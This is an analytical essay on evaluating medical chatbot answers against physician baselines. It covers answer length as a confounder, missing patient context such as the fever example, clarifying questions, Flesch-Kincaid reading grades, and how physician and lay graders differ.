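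The eight wins are also not independent evidence, because one underlying difference, such as a fuller answer, could produce most of them. Graders judged recall of knowledge by looking for relevant and correct facts, and an answer with more facts also tends to omit less and look safer. Pairing cancels graders' leniency but not their preference for fuller answers. It may even strengthen that preference, as it may have done in the r/AskDocs study.

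### How much longer the model's answers were

On the 140 questions, Med-PaLM 2's median answer was 794 characters long and the physicians' was 337.5. The longest physician answer was 615 characters, so more than half of the model's answers were longer than anything a physician wrote. Singhal and colleagues say the greater length may have raised the model's ratings in both tests.

Answer length may be a confounder, a factor that differs between the two sides and also affects the score. It could explain all nine pairwise results. A longer answer has room for more facts and caveats, which would help on the eight points the model won, and for more mistakes and irrelevant remarks, which would hurt on the ninth. This fits the data well but doesn't prove that length was the cause. Med-PaLM 2 also wrote longer answers than Med-PaLM, and graders didn't find significantly more inaccurate or irrelevant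 content in them (18.4% against 21.5%), so a better model can apparently write more without making more mistakes.

Longer answers don't always score higher. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice about medicines, physicians' answers outperformed ChatGPT's, although their median length was 77 words against ChatGPT's 186. However, the three evaluators recognised nearly every chatbot answer as AI-written, and an evaluator who distrusts chatbots could have marked those answers down for that reason.

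### Controlling length before grading

The most direct remedy is to make the answers equally long before anyone grades them. Researchers can select pairs of similar length from existing answers, but very few pairs in the Med-PaLM 2 study would have qualified, because three quarters of the physicians' answers had fewer than 420 characters and three quarters of the model's had more than 576.

A word limit is easier to apply, but it doesn't make the lengths equal, as the 270-word cap in *CQA-Eval* showed. In *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026), which compared chatbots on psychiatric questions, two chatbots had instructions to stay under 100 words. One averaged 84 words and the other 45. The ratio between those averages was slightly larger than the ratio between Med-PaLM's average length and the physicians'.

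Giving the model a target length works better. *Cancer-Myth* (2025) took 25 questions from a cancer support website, whose human answers averaged 237 words, and prompted three models to write answers of similar length, mainly so that the three cancer physicians grading them couldn't identify the source by length. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* gave the human and chatbot answers a similar length, layout and language style. Neither experiment had a physician baseline, though. Medical social workers wrote the human answers in the first, and trained researchers wrote them in the second, in reply to physicians' own clinical dilemmas.

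Fixing the length in a comparison with physicians would show only whether the model or the physicians use 60 words, or 130, more effectively. That is useful to know, but the result would depend on the number chosen. At 60 words the model has to drop material it would normally include, and at 130 the physicians have to write more than they normally would. A fair test would have both sides write at both lengths. If the model led at each, length couldn't be the reason. If its lead disappeared, the advantage came from how much the model wrote, and the next step would be to find out whether readers benefited from the extra text.

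### Adjusting for length afterwards

When the answers are already written, researchers can adjust statistically. They fit an equation such as

score = *a* + *b* × source + *c* × length

where "source" is 1 for the model and 0 for a physician. The number *c* estimates how much each extra word adds to the score, and *b* estimates the gap that would remain between a model's answer and a physician's answer of the same length. The diabetes study mentioned earlier made an adjustment for word count, and the chatbot kept its lead.

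This equation assumes that an extra word has the same effect whoever wrote the answer and however long it already is. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* gives a reason to doubt that. Clinicians' replies averaged 254 characters and AI replies 1,471. Among the clinicians' replies, one standard deviation of extra length went with 0.23 standard deviations of extra satisfaction. Among the AI replies, the figure was 0.10, which was not clearly different from zero. Extra sentences may help a very short reply but do little for one that is already long.

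The choice between these two figures greatly changes the result. If the clinicians' figure held from 254 to 1,471 characters, the extra length would add about 1.4 standard deviations of satisfaction, compared with about 0.3 under the AI figure. Neither estimate is reliable, because there are few replies of intermediate length to check them against. When one side's answers are all short and the other's are all long, the adjusted gap depends mostly on the researcher's assumptions.

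A more basic objection to adjusting for length, which would apply even if the lengths overlapped, is that some answers are longer because they say more that is useful. Adjustment is right if length impresses graders without helping the reader. In an example from Singhal and colleagues, someone asks for the best cure for typhoid. Med-PaLM's 19-word answer says that there is no cure but that antibiotics can treat it, and names three. Med-PaLM 2's answer, at about 110 words, also names three antibiotics, and adds that the choice depends on age, general health and pregnancy, that fever and dehydration may need treatment too, and that the patient should finish the course. Some of this is padding, but an adjustment for word count would discount the useful advice to finish the course just as much.

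Readers seem to welcome at least some of the extra length. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients rated the length of answers to questions about weight-loss surgery on a scale from 1 (far too short) to 5 (far too long), with 3 as ideal. Physicians' answers averaged 2.4 and the chatbot's 3.4, so the patients apparently wanted more than the physicians had written and slightly less than the chatbot had. Fully adjusting for length would give the chatbot no credit for coming closer to what patients wanted, but without any adjustment, it might win only because its answers are longer. I would therefore give more weight to a study that reports both adjusted and unadjusted results, and ideally asks readers about length, than to one that reports only the adjusted gap.

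### Newer commissioned baselines

The most fully documented recent baseline comes from Rwanda. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) recruited 14 general practitioners with two to five years of experience and six senior nurses with at least five. The questions came from 101 community health workers, who provide much of the basic care in rural areas. These workers have narrow medical training, so their questions aren't strictly lay questions. They recorded each patient's symptoms, age, sex and relevant history, what they had done and what they wanted to ask, which is far more detail than a search query contains. Local nurses rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 recordings, some for lacking information a clinician would need.

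The clinicians could listen to each recorded question or read it, and they answered in English or Kinyarwanda. They first had to summarise the question in their own words, which gives some assurance that they had understood it. They could dictate their answers and edit the transcript. General practitioners received about $5.43 per answer and nurses $3.80. The 20 clinicians produced 5,422 answers, an average of about 270 each. Payment per answer rewards speed, so these conditions may be closer to those of a busy clinic than to those of Google's study, which set no time limit.

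Six senior doctors graded a random sample on 11 criteria adapted from the Med-PaLM 2 study, each on a 5-point scale. Two graders scored every answer separately, then discussed any scores that were more than a point apart. The researchers dropped cases in which the graders couldn't settle their differences, which left 506 questions. All five models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash, scored significantly higher than the clinicians on every criterion. Gemini led the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points.

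The clinicians' scores followed a familiar pattern, with general practitioners averaging 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant content but only 3.38 for including everything important. Rutunda and colleagues think the graders favoured the models' structured, comprehensive answers over the clinicians' brief ones. So the study addresses the problem of missing scenario detail but not that of differences in answer length. Its baseline answers also came from fairly junior doctors and nurses, and more senior doctors graded them. This is a sensible comparison for Rwanda, where the researchers wanted to know what advice a health worker might get from such a service, but it doesn't show how the models would compare with the senior doctors.

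OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) compares a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, with physicians who wrote replies to representative health conversations. The physicians had unlimited time and could use the internet, but not AI. A separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses from physicians and models, and rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians on every criterion, including accuracy, completeness and communication. The model also had fewer specific failures, such as missing a warning sign or not asking for needed context.

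These conditions are as generous to the physicians as Google's were, and the result is more favourable to the model, since Google's physicians had kept an advantage in accuracy. The result may well be right, but the text of the announcement doesn't include scores, answer lengths or the number of physicians who wrote answers, so readers can't tell how large the lead was or whether longer answers contributed to it.

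OpenAI's study barred physicians from using AI to write their answers, a condition that hardly needed stating in 2023. The ban is necessary for comparing a model with unaided physicians, because otherwise some of the baseline might come from a chatbot. But fewer physicians probably work without AI each year. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers Responses to Patient Inquiries* tested both conditions. In that study, 36 doctors, nurses and community health workers in Lagos each answered 15 patient questions with their own knowledge and resources, and again with help from ChatGPT-3.5. If OpenAI had added an AI-assisted group of physicians, its study could also have tested whether a physician working with the model writes better answers than the model alone.

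## Questions without a clinical scenario

The physicians who wrote answers for Google did not know who was asking. This matters for a question like "Is a fever of 39 degrees something to worry about?", because the right answer depends on who has the fever.

Parents of a six-week-old baby with a fever should take the baby to an emergency department immediately. A healthy adult with flu can usually stay at home, rest, drink plenty and look out for warning signs such as trouble breathing. An adult on chemotherapy who has a fever should phone the hospital straight away, because the treatment can leave the body with too few white blood cells to fight an infection, and a fever may be the only early sign of one. The advice to stay at home that suits the adult with flu could be fatal for the other two.

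### Three people guessing at one patient

*A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "patient-context ambiguity" for cases where the question is clear and the medical knowledge exists, but the answer depends on a fact that only the patient can supply. Its example is "What should I take for a headache?", which needs a different answer for someone who is pregnant, has liver disease or takes a blood thinner.

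When a question leaves out a fact about the patient, the physician's baseline answer, the model's answer and the grading may each rest on a different assumption. For example, the physician might picture an adult with flu and write two reassuring lines, while the model answers as if a worried parent had asked. A grader who treats cancer patients might then mark both down for not mentioning chemotherapy. All three assumptions are reasonable, but the score partly measures how closely each answer's assumption matches the grader's.

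In an invented example, 60% of physicians who read the fever question picture the adult with flu, 25% the baby and 15% the chemotherapy patient. Each physician author writes an excellent answer for the patient they picture, and each grader gives a 5 if the answer suits the patient the grader pictures and a 2 if it doesn't. A randomly chosen author and grader picture the same patient 44.5% of the time (0.6² + 0.25² + 0.15²), so the physicians' answers average about 3.3. A model that always answers for the adult with flu matches 60% of graders and averages 3.8. It scores almost half a point higher without any better medical knowledge, because its answers are always for the patient most graders picture.

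With a panel of paediatricians who all assume the question is about a baby, the same model would score 2 and the physicians 2.75. Adding more questions of this kind wouldn't help, because the physicians' guesses would still differ from the graders' at about the same rate.

Models may well have a default patient. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) had a language model rate how well GPT-4o's answers to general questions would suit different kinds of reader. It rated the answers as best suited to young and middle-aged adults, people with middle to high incomes and people from Western cultures. This finding is tentative because human ratings agreed only weakly to moderately with the model's. A model with that default would be more likely to answer for the adult with flu than for the baby.

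### Four ways to answer without the facts

Real graders are less rigid than the ones in the example. Many will notice that the question doesn't describe the patient and will judge how the answer handles the omission. A writer has roughly four options.

One option is for the physician to assume a typical case: "A fever of 39 is common with flu and usually passes in a few days. Rest and drink plenty." This answer is short and easy to follow, but it can be dangerous for anyone whose case isn't typical. The reader also can't tell that the physician has assumed anything. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) describes how a model can give a confident answer by silently filling in values it never asked about, and a hurried physician can surely do the same.

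Alternatively, the writer can cover every case, with a paragraph each on newborns, toddlers, healthy adults, pregnant women, older people and people with weak immune systems. This answer contains the right advice for all three patients, but they have to read far enough to find it.

Conditional advice names only the facts that would change what the person should do: "If this is a baby under three months or someone having chemotherapy, get medical help now. Otherwise you can usually manage it at home, unless there's trouble breathing, confusion or a stiff neck." This takes only two sentences, but the writer has to know which facts matter, and readers have to recognise which facts apply to them. Someone who takes cancer tablets at home, for example, may not think of them as chemotherapy.

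Finally, the writer can ask who has the fever, how old they are, and whether they have any illness or are receiving treatment. The person asking gets no help until they reply, but the writer can then give the shortest and most precise answer of the four.

Most studies grade one reply to one question. This format most favors an answer that covers every case, because it will include the case each grader has in mind. An answer that assumes a typical case does well when the grader assumed the same one. Conditional advice should score well with a grader who thinks about safety, though it may look thin beside a longer answer. A reply that only asks a question does worst, a problem already seen with iCliniq.

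Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that the same format explains why chatbots so rarely ask. Developers train chatbots partly on people's choices between possible replies, and people who see only one turn may prefer a complete answer that presumes what the user meant over a clarifying question. The researchers didn't test this on human raters. In their training method, a simulated user responded to the model's question, the model answered, and the question got credit if that answer was what the user wanted. Models trained this way scored 4 to 5 points higher on a measure of correct answers than models trained on single turns. When asking and answering did equally well, the researchers favoured answering, so that models wouldn't learn to ask needlessly.

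Those results come from small models and factual questions, such as which kind of football someone meant. The fever question has only one meaning and lacks facts about the patient, but the grading problem is the same.

Graders can also penalise a chatbot for not asking for missing information. Draelos and colleagues had a separate label for this, "missing history taking". One example in their instructions to physicians is a chatbot that answers a question about "period bleeding" as if the patient were young and menstruating, without asking whether she has been through menopause. Another label, for poor writing, included answers so long that a critical fact came at the very end. With these labels, a grader can mark down an answer for making an unstated assumption or for leaving the rule for young infants until the end of a long text.

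A question is worth asking only if the reply could change the advice. Once a writer knows the patient is six weeks old, asking about a sore throat only delays the trip to hospital. *When to Stop Asking* (2026) notes that earlier tests mostly checked whether a model asks, declines to answer or points out what is missing, and that few checked whether the missing facts could still change the conclusion.

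Asking for missing information may improve answers greatly. Abbasian and colleagues took 1,034 computer-generated patient records, hid about half of each patient's symptoms, and asked five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, for a diagnosis. The models' first choice was exactly right in 0.6% to 11% of cases, whether they answered directly or rephrased the question first. When separate software first asked for the missing symptoms and passed on the replies, the models were right in 58% to 71%. Accuracy on the broad type of illness rose much less, from 75–84% to 89–91%, so the visible symptoms were usually enough for a rough answer.

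The researchers kept only cases in which the visible symptoms fitted several diagnoses, so the gain would be smaller for an ordinary mix of questions. Viral sinusitis made up 29% of the cases, so a program that gave everyone that diagnosis would have beaten every model that answered without the missing facts.

### What happens when the grader learns who the patient is

If graders without a scenario picture an average adult, they are likely to be too lenient towards answers that are risky for more vulnerable people. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safe for Whom?*, using health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in the two fields wrote profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability. A language model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without the profile and once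 with it. Adding the profile lowered the ratings for highly vulnerable users from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"), while ratings for users with low vulnerability stayed at 5 or rose slightly.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) applied the same scale to real conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The researchers built a profile of each user from details in their earlier conversations, such as an illness or a medicine. In the 5,657 conversations with a usable profile, about a quarter of those the judge had rated low-risk became high-risk once it had the profile, while only 6% to 10% of the high-risk ones became low-risk. Ratings of fitness advice changed most. The advice looked fairly safe without a profile, but with one the judge rated 55% to 68% of those conversations high-risk, depending on the country. Fasting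 or heavy lifting, for example, is fine for most people but risky for someone with an ulcer or recent surgery.

Reading a list of illnesses might make any judge more cautious, whatever the answer says. The steady scores for low-vulnerability users are evidence against this, but they don't rule it out. A bigger weakness is that both studies used a language model as the judge. Such judges can reach the same verdict as a clinician for different reasons. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), when a model and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing in only 24.6% of cases. The two studies also had no answers by physicians, so they show that scores fall when the judge knows the patient, but not whether a physician's score would fall more or less than a chatbot's.

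Malaviya and colleagues came closer to that question by testing whether context changes which of two answers graders prefer. They took 1,881 questions that needed more context from general collections used to test chatbots, and added invented follow-up questions and replies to each. For "Is coffee good for you?", a follow-up might be whether the person has high blood pressure, with the reply "Yes". They compared three pairs of models under three conditions. For each pair and condition, human graders compared the models' answers to 100 of the questions, with three graders per question. The table shows the share of questions each model won; the rest were ties.

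| Who had the context | GPT-4o v Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v Llama 3.1 405B | Gemma 2 27B v Jamba 1.5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% v 49% | 59% v 38% | 39% v 54% |
| Only the graders | 41% v 51% | 46% v 36% | 37% v 50% |
| The models and the graders | 53% v 33% | 56% v 24% | 49% v 34% |

With human graders, the winner changed in two of the three pairs, but only when the models answering the questions also had the context. When only the graders had it, both answers were written for a general reader and probably suited the particular patient about equally badly. When language models graded the answers, the winner changed in all three pairs even when only the graders had the context, though one pair was almost tied without it. A study that relies on automated grading may therefore exaggerate the effect of context.

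The samples are small. With context, GPT-4o went from losing by about 33 questions to 40 to winning by about 48 to 30, a swing that could just barely be luck. The models were also old, and most of the questions weren't medical. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to assume that the winner on bare questions would also win with a scenario. The graders also agreed slightly more when context was included.

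### Which facts change the answer

How much a clinical scenario matters depends on the question. An explanation of what a fever is would be nearly the same for a baby, an adult with flu and a chemotherapy patient, but advice on whether to go to hospital would differ.

The cancer-messaging study, *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, sorted 4,257 message exchanges from 17 oncologists in China into patient education, such as explaining a scan report, and medical decisions, such as choosing a treatment. For education, three oncologists rated 97.3% of GPT-4's replies fully complete, against 93.6% of the physicians', and a panel of patients trusted both about equally. For decisions, the patients found 93.3% of the physicians' replies at least moderately trustworthy, but only 50.7% of GPT-4's. The oncologists rated these replies much closer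 on accuracy, judging 98.0% of the physicians' and 96.9% of GPT-4's fully accurate.

This result fits the idea that physicians do relatively better when the answer depends on the individual, but it doesn't test it. The two groups contain different messages, and the ones about decisions may have been harder. GPT-4 also received each patient's age, symptoms, test results and treatment history, so its low scores can't be due to receiving only the question. The oncologists may have known more, since some messages came from their existing patients.

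To hide which replies came from the chatbot, the researchers also deleted GPT-4's recommendations to seek professional advice. In a reply to someone with a fever during chemotherapy, "contact your doctor now" is the most important line. Deleting such a recommendation can remove the part of the answer that deals with missing facts.

A researcher who writes scenarios has to choose which details to include. In *MedPAIR*, Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025) asked 36 physician trainees to read exam-style cases, choose an answer and mark every sentence as highly relevant, slightly relevant or irrelevant. The final collection has 1,300 questions. The researchers then estimated which sentences four language models relied on. These estimates matched the trainees' labels 45% to 66% of the time, depending on the model, so the models and trainees evidently used different facts from the same cases. The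 models sometimes relied on an extreme but irrelevant laboratory value or missed a subtle clue.

Keeping only the sentences labelled highly relevant raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 1 to 25 percentage points, depending on the source of the questions. This suggests that a long scenario can make a model less accurate, though the gain probably overstates the effect. Fewer than half of the trainees' submissions had the right answer, and the labels came from trainees who had answered correctly, so their choice of sentences was itself a hint.

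The sentences that trainees considered less relevant often described medicines, allergies, travel or smoking. Their judgement may be reasonable in an exam that asks for a diagnosis, but in the fever question, the chemotherapy patient needs to go to hospital only because of a medicine. The scenario for a lay question should therefore include the facts that would change the advice, even when they don't help identify the disease.

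Physicians' answers can depend as much on the type of visit as on the patient. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a 2017 survey in which 137 primary-care physicians read about two patients with several risk factors, including smoking, obesity and high blood pressure. For each patient, the physicians rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to discuss each of about a dozen preventive services, such as cancer screening or advice on diet. They gave one set of ratings for a 40-minute visit and another for a 20-minute visit about an urgent problem that left five minutes for prevention. Seven language models, each playing 137 invented physicians, took the same survey.

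In the short visit, physicians and models were both likely to discuss fewer services. The median for the two groups combined fell from 11.5 to 4 for one patient and from 9 to 4 for the other. The physicians also disagreed more with each other. The median standard deviation of their ratings rose from 0.77 to 1.39 for one patient and from 0.86 to 1.33 for the other.

Adding a fact to a scenario can therefore make physicians disagree more. With 40 minutes they could discuss nearly everything, so they had little to disagree about, but with five minutes they had to choose topics and chose differently. In the short visits, 38% of physicians were likely to bring up lifestyle topics such as diet and exercise, compared with 9% of the models' invented physicians. A model that omitted these topics would look neglectful if the baseline answer came from one of those 38%, but not if it came from one of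 the other 62%. These figures are based on ratings of what a physician might raise, and written answers could vary more or less. Still, if a scenario doesn't specify how much time or access to care the patient has, the physician writing the answer has to guess.

Wording matters too, though apparently much less. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models the same summaries of clinical trials and asked about each treatment in opposite ways, for example "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" The models' conclusions agreed in 72.0% of the oppositely worded pairs, compared with 76.2% when the researchers asked the positive version twice. Opposite wording therefore lowered agreement by about four percentage points, while repeating the same question produced a different conclusion almost a quarter of the time. In longer conversations, where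 the user kept pushing one view, the drop due to wording grew to nearly eight points.

This experiment included no physicians, and a language model judged whether conclusions agreed. Even so, a study should give the model and the physicians who write the baseline answers exactly the same wording, which is easy to do. Either may respond differently to "Should I worry about a fever of 39?" than to "A fever of 39 is nothing to worry about, right?"

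### The case for bare questions

The best argument for testing without a scenario is that many people ask health questions without giving one. According to *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of health conversations with chatbots, patients generally leave details out of their first message, partly because they don't know which ones matter. One person asked how to lower a laboratory value and only later mentioned that a clinician had called it genetic and said nothing could be done about it. A test that supplies all the facts at the start doesn't measure how a chatbot responds when such details are missing.

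A full scenario also gives away part of the answer. If the question says that the patient is on chemotherapy, a physician or model answering it will recognize that this probably matters. A question without a scenario tests whether they consider chemotherapy when nobody has mentioned it, which is harder.

Kempermann and colleagues asked regular chatbot users which facts about themselves they would be most likely to mention, and asked professionals which were most relevant to safe advice. On health topics, the two groups' top five had an average of 4.5 facts in common, which seems to contradict the claim that patients don't know what matters. But both groups were ranking a ready-made list of 14 facts, which people typing the fever question don't have. People may also disclose different facts from the ones they say they would.

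Questions taken from search suggestions are realistic for a search engine, but people may tell a chatbot more. People who post on r/AskDocs, for example, give far more detail. People also add facts later in a conversation, or have already mentioned them in an earlier one.

The main weakness of testing with questions that lack a clinical scenario is that the results can't show how well physicians or chatbots answer once they know the facts of a case. A physician who writes a vague paragraph about fever might give perfect advice about a chemotherapy patient, and a model that lists every risk group might still get the urgency wrong for one of them. A high score on these questions is evidence of skill at writing for an unknown reader, which is more useful for a public website than for a service that has the patient's record.

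A few added facts may not be enough. Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the user to each question and collected new answers. For highly vulnerable users, the safety score from a judge who had the full profile rose from 3 to almost 4, about a point lower than the score from a judge who didn't have it. Evidently, the five facts left out some of what made the advice unsafe for these users, or the models didn't use them properly.

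### Why both sides need the same facts

Suppose the patient with the fever is the one on chemotherapy, and only the physician writing the answer knows this. The physician writes "Phone your cancer team now", and the model gives a general answer about fever. The physician's answer is judged better, but the result measures the value of knowing about the chemotherapy. If only the model had been told, its answer would have been judged better for the same reason. When both are told, a difference between the answers comes from how each used that information.

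The grader also needs the clinical scenario. Without it, a grader who pictures an adult with flu may think "phone your cancer team now" is alarmist, or not understand why the answer mentions cancer, and mark the correct answer down.

*Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) studies chatbots that help patients dress a wound. Some questions depended on things the chatbot couldn't see, as when a patient was trying to identify the Vaseline packet. The medical expert who prepared the reference answers therefore had only the text that the models had. If the expert had also seen pictures, the models would have lost marks for being unable to see. Adding medical and procedural context reduced errors in all seven models but didn't eliminate them, and the remaining errors are easier to attribute to the models.

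The same principle complicates the results from donated ChatGPT conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's profiles contain information about a user that could plausibly have been available to ChatGPT from earlier conversations, but the model may not have received those conversations along with the question. Some of the answers that became high-risk may have been reasonable given the information the model received.

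It is acceptable for one side to have more information if the aim is to compare two services as they really operate. A health system might reasonably compare a family doctor who has the patient's record open with a public chatbot that doesn't. But a win for the doctor would then be weak evidence about who gives better advice, and connecting the chatbot to the record might reverse the result.

A researcher can give the model and the physician writing the answer equal access to the facts without stating them all at the start. The researcher prepares a fact sheet for each patient, gives both only the bare question, and releases a fact when either asks for it. Abbasian and colleagues' simulated patients worked much like this, answering from the hidden part of their records. The grader reads the whole exchange alongside the sheet, so a physician who asks "How old is the baby?" and then says to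 go to hospital gets credit for both. The researcher should also count the questions, because a model can easily generate fifteen, and a parent with a feverish six-week-old shouldn't have to answer them all.

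## Who the answer is for

Even when everyone has the same fact sheet and agrees on the right advice, the best wording depends on the recipient. Two people on chemotherapy might each have a fever and need to phone the hospital. One is a retired teacher whose husband had the same treatment last year. She has a thermometer and keeps the ward's number on the fridge. The other is a man who reads English slowly, has no thermometer, lives an hour from the hospital without a car, and fears that the fever means his cancer is spreading. "Phone your cancer team now" is correct for both and almost all she needs. He also needs to know which number to ring at night, what to do if he can't take his temperature, and that the danger is an infection, which doctors can treat.

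A physician writing an answer needs to know how well the recipient reads and in which language, what they already know, what worries them, and what they can do. The recipient may not be the patient. When a baby has a fever, the answer goes to a parent, who may be wondering whether seeking care can wait until morning or whether they caused the fever.

In its Med-PaLM 2 study, Google asked physicians to write for a lay person of average reading comprehension. This sets a rough reading level but doesn't specify the reader's language, knowledge, worries or means. The teacher probably reads better than average and the man worse, so the description fits neither of them. *Readability for Developing and Pretesting Concepts, Messages, Materials, and Activities*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, says there is no single best reading level because Americans' skills vary so much. It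 recommends writing at no higher than a seventh- or eighth-grade level and notes that many people read below that.

Without a description of the recipient, physicians and graders have to guess, just as they do when the clinical scenario is missing.

### Working out a reading grade

Reading level is the easiest of these things to put a number on, and most studies use the Flesch-Kincaid grade. *The Biased Oracle* (2025), a study of how chatbots explain diagnoses, gives the formula:

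grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Here is one way to answer the chemotherapy patient:

"If you develop a fever while you are having chemotherapy, contact the hospital at once, because an infection could spread. Do not take paracetamol before you have measured your temperature, since it can mask a fever without treating the infection. If nobody answers the phone, go to the nearest emergency department and tell the staff that you are having chemotherapy."

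And here is nearly the same advice in plainer words:

"If you have a fever while on chemo, call the hospital right away. You may have an infection, and it could spread fast. Check your temperature before you take paracetamol, which can hide a fever. If no one answers, go to the nearest emergency department. As soon as you arrive, tell the staff you are on chemo."

Both versions have 60 words.

| | First version | Second version |
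|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 60 ÷ 3 = 20 | 60 ÷ 5 = 12 |
| Syllables per word | 102 ÷ 60 = 1.7 | 84 ÷ 60 = 1.4 |
| Calculation | 7.80 + 20.06 − 15.59 | 4.68 + 16.52 − 15.59 |
| Grade | 12.3 | 5.6 |

The first version scores at the level of the last year of US high school, and the second at about the end of primary school. Shorter sentences account for 3.1 grades of the 6.7-grade difference, and shorter words account for the rest.

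### What the formula misses

If someone changes "before" to "after" in the second version, the patient takes paracetamol first and may miss the fever. The score stays at 5.6 because both words have two syllables. Reversing the order of the sentences doesn't change the score either.

Syllable count is also a poor guide to whether a reader knows a word. Writing "chemotherapy" for "chemo" in the second version raises the score by 1.2 grades, though someone who has the treatment every three weeks knows both words. "Stent" and "sepsis" are short, but many people don't know what they mean. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), who introduced the grade formula in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, thought that repeated technical words would make a text look harder than it was for readers who used those words at work.

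Kincaid and colleagues developed their readability formula by testing 531 enlisted members of the US Navy. They gave them passages from training manuals, on subjects such as rope, welding and when to salute, with every fifth word removed. They set a passage's grade at the reading level where half of the readers could fill in at least 35% of the gaps, then looked for the formula that best predicted those grades. They described the result as "specifically for Navy use". A score of 5.6 therefore doesn't mean that everyone who reads at that level will understand the answer, and someone who is feverish and frightened is even less likely to.

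Other readability formulas can reverse a comparison. *Making Knowledge Accessible* (2025) compared biomedical texts simplified by humans with texts simplified by two language models, Mistral and QWen. The models' texts were easier by the Flesch-Kincaid formula, at grades 11.8 and 11.5 against 12.7 for the human texts. But the human texts were about three grades easier by the Dale-Chall formula, which uses a list of familiar words (9.4 against 12.3 and 12.4). Because formulas can disagree in this way, *RephQA* (2025), a test of chatbots on public-health questions, also measures the share of words in an answer that are professional health terms.

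US health agencies are wary of these scores. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns of their "narrow and mechanical focus" in *Tip 6. Use Caution With Readability Formulas for Quality Reports*. *Toolkit Part 7*, a government guide to written health material, advises treating a grade as a general range of difficulty and says that imposing a required grade can do harm. For example, a writer who has to reach grade 6 can do so by cutting every "because", but then the patient no longer knows why the phone call is urgent.

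Used as a rough range, the scores show that physicians tend to write above the recommended level. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), physician-written answers from MedQuAD, a collection of medical questions and answers, averaged grade 11.5. GPT-5 and Claude, with no special instructions, wrote significantly more complex text. But a model can write more simply when it is told about the reader. *The Biased Oracle* reports that Claude's explanations for patients with a high-school education or less were at about grade 6.8, and that Claude adapted to education more than the other model in the study. If a researcher describes the recipient to the model but not to the physicians, the model's answers may be clearer for that reason alone.

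### Physicians and lay people as graders

Physicians can judge whether an answer is accurate and whether following it could hurt someone. They are less good at judging whether it is clear, because they already know what it explains. Lay people are better at judging clarity than accuracy or potential harm. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) divided the grading accordingly. Five physicians and ten lay people read three chatbots' answers to the same 30 posts from r/AskDocs, without knowing which chatbot had written which. Each group rated the answers on its own set of 1-to-5 scales.

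| Graders | Scale | ChatGPT 5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | Accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians | Completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians | Potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Lay people | Clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Lay people | Ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Lay people | Trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |

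The physicians ranked ChatGPT first and Gemini last for accuracy and completeness. The lay graders ranked the three chatbots in the opposite order for ease of understanding. The lay graders trusted all three about equally, with 0.15 points between the highest and lowest ratings, while the physicians' accuracy ratings differed by 0.54 points. Lay people's trust ratings alone would have made the chatbots look about equally good.

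Afolabi and colleagues also compared the two groups' ratings of individual answers. Among ChatGPT's 30 answers, those that physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand, with correlations of about −0.37 (0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). Lay trust rose with physicians' accuracy ratings for Gemini (0.47), but barely for ChatGPT (0.03) or Claude (0.12). It also rose with physicians' ratings of logical consistency for ChatGPT (0.50) and Gemini (0.45). The researchers calculated 45 such correlations, and about two would pass the usual significance test by chance. The two negative ones only just passed, so they are only weak evidence that more thorough answers are harder to understand.

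The lay graders were about 25 years old on average, and all had a degree or were studying for one. Text they found easy might still be too hard for the man with no thermometer. The experiment also had no physician-written answers, so it gives evidence about graders but not about how a physician baseline would have done.

### The patients who rated forum answers

Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues (2024), in *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, had patients grade answers from physicians and from ChatGPT. They took 100 questions from a German website where specialists reply to the public, with 20 each from trauma surgery, general surgery, ear, nose and throat medicine, paediatrics and internal medicine. In August 2023 they put the same questions to ChatGPT-4, now long out of date, and asked it to reply as a physician would. Sixty-four patients from a hospital and nearby practices scored each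 answer from 1 to 5 for empathy and for whether it would have helped them. Fifteen physicians, three from each specialty, scored the same two points and also judged correctness and potential harm.

Patients rated ChatGPT's answers higher than those of the website's physicians for both empathy (4.18 against 2.70) and usefulness (4.04 against 2.98). The physicians who graded the answers also favored ChatGPT and scored it higher for correctness (4.51 against 3.55). They saw potentially harmful advice in about 5% of their ratings of ChatGPT and 16.6% of their ratings of the website's physicians.

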